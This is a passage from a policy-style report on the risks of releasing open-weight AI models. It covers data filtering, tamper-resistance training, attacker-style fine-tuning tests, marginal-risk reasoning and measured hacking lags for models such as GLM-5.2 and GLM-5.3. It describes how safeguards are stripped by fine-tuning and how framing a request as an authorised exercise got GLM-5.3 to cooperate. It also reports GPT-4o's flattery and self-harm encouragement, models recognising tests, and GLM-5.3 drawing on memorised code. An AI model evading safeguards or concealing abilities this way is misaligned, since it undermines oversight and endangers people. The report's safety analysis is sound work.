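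*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published gpt-oss, and people later downloaded the larger of its two models more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it, and people who liked the fault could keep the old version.

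A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take them back once they are public. A mistaken decision to wait is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken decision to publish.

A published model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests described earlier, better harnesses raised the scores of unchanged models by tens of percentage points. To judge whether a model is safe to publish, a developer therefore has to guess what software other people will write for it.

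### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model usually combines several safeguards, so one can catch what another misses. Most depend on the model running on computers the developer controls.

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests, and the developer can retrain it when people find ways around this | Come with the weights, but users can change the weights |
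| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | There is no account to ban |
| Updates | Every user gets a correction at once | Only people who choose to install it get it |
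| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can remove only its own download |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The model can't easily explain what it never learned | Remain until someone trains the model on the missing material |

Trained refusals and gaps in knowledge are the only safeguards on this list that come with the weights. People can often cheaply remove safeguards trained into published weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of hacking abilities in recent open-weight models.

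People have already caused harm with altered open-weight models. According to Casper and colleagues, people have made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A company that hosts an open model can restore some of the lost protection by filtering requests and banning customers. This probably stops some casual misuse, but a determined person can look for a less careful host, and a well-funded group can buy or rent its own servers.

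Researchers are also trying to recover a little of the monitoring that developers lose when they publish weights. A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights so that others can recognise copies, and statistical tests can sometimes show whether one model descends from another. These methods may help a developer enforce a licence or learn how far a model has spread, but they don't stop anyone from using it. Watermarks that are harder to remove also tend to be easier to notice.

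### Filtering the training data

A model that never learns something dangerous doesn't need to be taught to refuse questions about it. Developers can try to prevent such learning by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is the most thorough test of this approach on language models. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch that differed only in their training data.

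To filter hundreds of millions of documents cheaply, they worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms that are common in writing about biological threats. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the rest and estimated whether each was really about the unwanted subjects.

This took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total.

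The team tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

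O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the subjects they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added after their initial training. Training the filtered models on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a company that adapts such a model for ordinary work is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

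Filtering can be more precise than this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on farming that mentions a disease in one sentence loses only that sentence or part of it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

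slowdown = *C* ÷ *C*′

*C* is the compute used to train the filtered model, and *C*′ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000 from removing tokens and about 30 from removing documents. The model trained without medical tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

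Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, but that the result depends on how the data is filtered. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

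### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. This failure is smaller than it seems, because someone who already has the right document needs a model's help less. But many agents can now search for documents themselves. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model with search is much less useful on complex tasks if it never learned the subject.

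An attacker can also train the knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 10,000-step run would cost about $50. They treat that as enough training to undo the safeguard, while O'Brien's team describes its models as resistant throughout the run. Even if a full reversal took ten times as long, an organised group could easily afford it.

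The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien's team points out that other researchers spent more than $200,000 preparing the harmless documents and test questions it used, and that dangerous material would require rarer expertise. How much this protects anyone depends on the subject. Maiwald's team, which includes AISI researchers, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. When it removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. The team then trained them on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, and restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80.

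Undoing the filtering took more effort in larger models, so filtering might protect a much larger model better, but nobody has shown that it does. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, although it uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

The only published result for a large commercial model is discouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the cut had no substantial effect on the model's biology performance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability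 would predict.

This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. A model may learn a fact almost as well from 50 documents as from 100. The comparison also wasn't controlled, since the two models differed in other ways. Based on the comparison, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by adding biology text back. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable, but they didn't test this. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how they checked the result, so it is hard to tell which details of the filtering matter.

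### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after its main training. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model on harmful and harmless examples so that its internal activity becomes scrambled for the harmful ones and stays the same for the harmless ones. Another method simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack fail. Both take much less compute than training a new model on filtered data.

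O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on the unfiltered version of their model. As long as nobody changed the weights, it suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it did little damage to other abilities. Under further training it failed much sooner than filtering, even when the new text had nothing to do with biology. This is probably because methods like circuit breaking mostly hide knowledge still in the weights, and relearning something hidden takes less training than learning it for the first time.

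Results across the field are similar. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack them, the best ones last several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien's team left out TAR, a well-known method, partly because earlier tests had found both problems with it.

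Circuit breaking works better when combined with filtering. It made the models worse at using harmful information from a document they were given, which filtering alone doesn't do. Still, no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents used together. The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this often improved their scores on the test questions, perhaps because even false biology texts made them more familiar with the subject.

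### Removable modules

Filtering the training data produces a model that lacks the removed knowledge for all users, including vaccine researchers. To serve those researchers too, the developer would have to train a second model on all the data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to get both from one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Most of the team work at the technology company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

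A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, GRAM adds a few small modules to the main block, or core, one for each sensitive subject. If *x* is what enters the block, the output is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core learns from only some of it. Specialised knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in place for approved users. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

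In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the model's general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. GRAM used a fifth as much computing as the five filtered models.

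GRAM did better than filtering when the team removed the subject labels from half of the data, which makes it more like real training data. The team measured how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as the model each method produced. The figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering (lower is better). Filtering lets every unlabelled virology text into the core. With GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such text and seems to absorb most of what can be learned from it.

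Even at 60%, "deleted" is too strong a word, because the model still predicts virology text fairly well. Much of that prediction depends on ordinary English and general science. The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deletion set larger models back further, compared with ordinary models of the same size. The larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

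The evidence on tampering is weaker. The models resisted further training on a deleted subject about as well as filtered models did, but the team tested this with only about half a million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as many. The team measured only how well its models predict text and doesn't know what happens when a developer later teaches such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Amodei mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

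If confining sensitive knowledge to separate modules works at full scale, a developer could publish a model without those modules and offer the complete version to approved users. This would suit virology better than cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so no training method can fully separate offensive from defensive skills. A version of GLM-5.2 without hacking knowledge would have been much less useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

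### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers have usually tested an open-weight model by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. This measures only the version they publish. Other people can change the weights, so a developer also needs to know what the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI altered it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further to do as well as possible at hacking exercises and at biology tasks, for which it had a web browser. OpenAI didn't release the altered models.

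One biology test shows why it was necessary to test an altered version of the model. The published model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so its score didn't measure its knowledge of the subject. The altered model scored higher than human experts.

The altered model was still somewhat weaker than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two scored about the same on tests from the non-profit SecureBio. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test and could not break into any of the five simulated networks without hints.

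OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. The company also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss, so it considered the added danger small.

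These tests are good evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in August 2025, because few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training its own model. They can't establish the most harm anyone could ever do with it. OpenAI used fairly little specialist data and simple harnesses, and it was evaluating its own product. It also didn't give the competing open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

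The result doesn't carry over to newer models. In AISI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four to seven months older on hacking tasks, and those closed models were far more capable than o3. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Test results are also hard to compare unless developers say whom they are guarding against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before testing, by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that is safe in the hands of a beginner with a weekend to work on it may be dangerous if a funded team has a year.

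The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Missing one is more serious when the weights are public, because the developer of a closed model can still respond if the ability shows up later.

### Misuse of closed models

Supporters of open release can object that closed models aren't safe either, because people get around their safeguards and thieves could steal their weights. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments have used AI tools in real cyberattacks, according to AI companies' own investigations. Anthropic accepts that a determined attacker may get past its refusals and filters. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and closed OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

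The objection is right that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. But the developer of a closed model gets repeated chances to notice misuse and stop it. Suppose it detects each harmful request with probability *d*, and that its chances of detecting different requests are independent. Someone who makes *n* harmful requests goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d*, the chance of detecting each harmful request, is only 5%, a person who makes 10 such requests has a 60% chance of going unnoticed, and a person who makes 100 has less than a 1% chance. If the person runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer cannot detect any of the requests, however many there are.

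Real attackers do better than the formula suggests, because they can spread their requests over many accounts and open new ones after a ban. The resellers that Anthropic accused of helping Chinese companies did both. Detection also comes too late if one answer is enough to do the damage. A closed model's advantage is therefore greatest against long campaigns, such as a series of cyberattacks, and smallest against someone who needs a single piece of information.

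A closed developer can also fix a safeguard that has failed. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 covered every user as soon as the model returned. Z.ai could not add a filter for everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2.

A closed model comes closest to an open one when its weights are stolen. The thief can ignore the developer's filters, monitoring and bans, as anyone with a downloaded model can. But a thief who spent heavily to get a secret copy, such as a foreign intelligence service, has reasons to keep it secret, while publication gives the model to everyone at once. If the thief did publish the weights, the developer would lose the same control as if it had released them itself. The risk of theft is a strong reason to improve security and to build protection into closed models too, but a weak reason to give up the remaining safeguards before any theft has happened.

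## How much danger one more release adds

The harm a release causes depends on what people could already do without it. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers adds little danger if three other free models can do the same, and much more if it is the first. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to judge this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They called the added danger marginal risk:

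marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 2% to 2.5%. The release's marginal risk is 0.5% × $1 billion, or $5 million a year. Marginal risk is negative if defenders use the model to prevent more harm than attackers cause with it.

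Kapoor and colleagues asked anyone who warns about open models to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence of how much risk the models add. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to measure this marginal risk for most kinds of harm. Governments and companies have since measured models' hacking ability in some detail, but the evidence on biology is still limited.

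### What to compare a release with

The danger a new model adds depends on the baseline, meaning the tools an attacker would have without it. In an invented example, an amateur attempting a harmful project has a 5% chance of success with the new model.

| What the amateur would use otherwise | Chance of success without the new model | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 4 points |
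| Closed models with safeguards | 3% | 2 points |
| Existing open-weight models | 4% | 1 point |

A sensible attacker would use the best tool available, so the release adds only 1 point. Comparing the new model only with web search overstates the danger it adds, because it counts help that older models already give. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models when it judged that the model added little danger. The added danger would probably have seemed greater in a comparison with a search engine.

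The closed-model baseline depends on how well the safeguards hold. If the amateur could easily get around them, the baseline might be 4.5% rather than 3%, and the release would add only half a percentage point. The baseline also varies by attacker. A foreign intelligence service with its own hackers may gain almost nothing from a model that greatly expands what a teenager can do.

### Many small additions

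Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.3 percentage points. Each can truthfully call its own addition small. If *R*₀ is the chance before the first release and *R*₁₀ the chance after the tenth, the additions sum to

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*₁₀ − *R*₉) = *R*₁₀ − *R*₀ = 3 points

Ten releases have together raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 4%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than half a percentage point would have approved all of them.

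Measuring every release against the situation before the first one doesn't solve this, because the tenth developer would be held responsible for 3 points of danger when stopping that release would prevent only 0.3. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but whoever writes the rule for all the decisions also has to consider the total. A government could, for example, set a limit of 1.5 points, which would allow five of these releases and delay the rest until defences improved. It would then have to decide which five, and would need much more precise estimates than anyone has.

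The objection is weaker when the models are near-copies. Ten equally capable models published in the same month might add 0.3 points in total, because an attacker needs only one. The objection is strongest when each model is slightly better than the last, which describes the open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026 fairly well.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Soon after Kimi K3 came out, a columnist argued in Semafor's *View* that enforcing a ban on open models is futile and that people should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. The argument is about what governments can achieve, but a developer can also use it to justify releasing a model, because holding back seems pointless if a rival will soon release an equally capable one.

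Even when the prediction is right, the release brings the danger forward. Suppose a rival will publish an equal model *d* months later with probability *p*, and otherwise nobody will for the next *H* months. The release then adds, on average,

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

months in which attackers can download a model that good. With an 80% chance of a rival's release in three months, and a horizon of two years, this is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24 = 7.2 months. Two-thirds of that comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would have published. A developer who is fairly sure about its rivals can therefore still add a lot of danger by being wrong.

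The prediction that other companies will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies each publish because they expect the other four to, all five are right, but only because they all reasoned the same way.

The argument that one more release adds little danger is strongest for a model that trails one people can already download. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so Ergo probably added little general ability that attackers couldn't already get. The argument is weak for the first open model with a dangerous skill, and it takes testing to find out which models are first.

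### The British and American tests

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the lag for hacking. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways:

- It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally called for a specialist with ten years or more. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
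- It set them loose in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. In the network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

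GLM-5.2 matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the second problem.

A full run in the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, but the extra runs would help little if the model got stuck in the same place every time. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

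Real companies should be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

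The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and got a similar result for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking on par with that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test, so developers' own scores on public tests deserve some suspicion.

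A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores them by how much control their attacks gain. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to work on an exploit.

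UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and the best closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
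| Full runs completed in the network, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score had been 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so a difference of two or three points means little. Attackers can try again, so one success in ten runs is less reassuring than it sounds. If each run had a 10% chance of success, 20 runs would give an 88% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). But with only ten runs, the true chance could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and in a real network each failed attempt might alert somebody.

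### Why estimates of the lag differ

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. Lyptus Research estimated it for hacking, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated it from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI has estimates for both general ability and hacking, and the hacking estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's estimates for two more models appear in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

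| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Kumari | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
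| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Long tasks | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Decoder | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ only because they count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which means March or April. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also gives April.

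Sources disagree more about the trend. CAISI concluded from DeepSeek V4 Pro that Chinese models were falling further behind, while AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between American and Chinese models stayed about the same. One strong or weak release can change these estimates by months, so none of these trends is very certain.

Lyptus estimated that the hacking tasks models can complete half the time have doubled in length every 5.7 months since 2024, measured by how long a human expert would need. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks roughly 61% as long (2^(−4/5.7)), and a model seven months behind can handle tasks roughly 43% as long. Spending more on tokens can make up for the lag. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose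 from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

An attacker who wants complete privacy is further behind than the table suggests. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

### A defender who needs nine months

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace old systems and start installing fixes quickly, and begins on the day a closed model shows a new hacking ability. If an open-weight model matches that ability *L* months later, the group is exposed for

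9 − *L* months

With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, that is 2 to 5 months. With the 6-to-10-month lag AISI measured for most of 2025, it would have been 3 months at worst and none at best.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the hospital starts on the first day, since few organisations do. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 software flaws, but most hospitals had to wait for others to fix the software they use. An organisation that starts two months late is exposed for four to seven months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

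New abilities also keep arriving. If closed models made a jump like April's every five months, and each jump left the hospital exposed for five months, the hospital would always be exposed to something. Exposure doesn't mean that anyone will attack, or that an attack will succeed. A hospital that could prepare in three months would never be exposed, so faster defence can achieve as much as a slower release.

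### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 provided the first real evidence on whether an open-weight model would soon match the jump of April 2026, which AISI had left open. Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to Axios, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the scores of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored below both. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its size as 700 billion parameters, a quarter of Kimi K3's, so more people can afford to run it.

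Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder in-house test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

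The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could be due to chance. The percentages also depend heavily on how testers set up the task, so it is safer to compare models within one test than across tests. In July the best closed models had achieved the most serious kind of attack on about half of the ExploitBench flaws, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview in this test.

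Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack within a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single examples, and Kumari's account doesn't include a success rate.

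Safeguards did little to prevent this. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it cooperated 64% of the time when the tester described the work as an authorised security exercise, and every time after the researchers altered its weights. The same approaches didn't work on Claude with its safeguards on.

Anthropic sells competing models and wants governments to test models like this one, so its report needs support from others. It has a good deal:

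- Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking up to that time, in an assessment published twelve days before Anthropic's.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Epoch AI ran a controlled test in which the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received.

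The Firefox result is a particular problem for defenders because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now use a cheap model to exploit it before people update.

Results from the security company Irregular are more mixed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

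Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, sometimes just for an early clue. Closed models do this too. Because of this recall, some tests overstate how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. Memory is a less likely explanation for the attacks on the browser's unknown flaws.

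When GLM-5.3 came out, nobody could get the same ability by downloading Kimi K3 or an earlier GLM. "Someone else will release it anyway" is a poor defence of this release, because no one else had yet done so. A rival may well have matched it a few months later, in which case the release brought the danger forward by those months.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it justified publishing the model by writing that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and offered to scan open-source projects for free. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model can help defenders. But we can't tell from Z.ai's count how many of the flaws have been fixed, and Z.ai conceded that it can't control what people do with the weights.

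### Biological risk

Hacking tests have a clear result, because an attack either works or doesn't. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers use written questions and harmless laboratory work.

In OpenAI's tests, described earlier, even an altered version of gpt-oss fell below the company's "High" danger level and was only slightly ahead of other open-weight models. This was a reasonable case for one release in August 2025, but the argument weakens as releases accumulate, because each new developer can cite all the models released before its own.

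Open models have become much more capable since then. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released with its "High" safeguards for biology as a precaution. General ability isn't the same as skill in biology, but it is a reason to test for that skill before assuming that the gpt-oss result still applies. CAISI did test GLM-5.2's willingness to help, and found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so wrong answers could score as well as correct ones.

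The best evidence on what AI adds to web search comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with only the internet, then gave them a series of tasks like those involved in working with viruses. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be chance.

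This suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about newer models or people who already have some training. A trial of this size also can't detect the very small probabilities that matter here. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. Nobody has shown that any open-weight model does this, and no existing test could rule it out. Developers can use numbers to argue about marginal risk in hacking, but their arguments about biology are mostly about how cautious to be.

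### Documented misuse

All these tests measure what a model can do for a tester, not how often people use models to cause harm. The clearest documented harm from open-weight models is still the abuse material that people make with altered image generators.

Much less has been documented for open language models. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Even this isn't clear evidence about open weights, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release, but people make such versions mainly for security exercises, according to Tom's Hardware. Downloads of these versions also don't show that anyone has used them in an attack.

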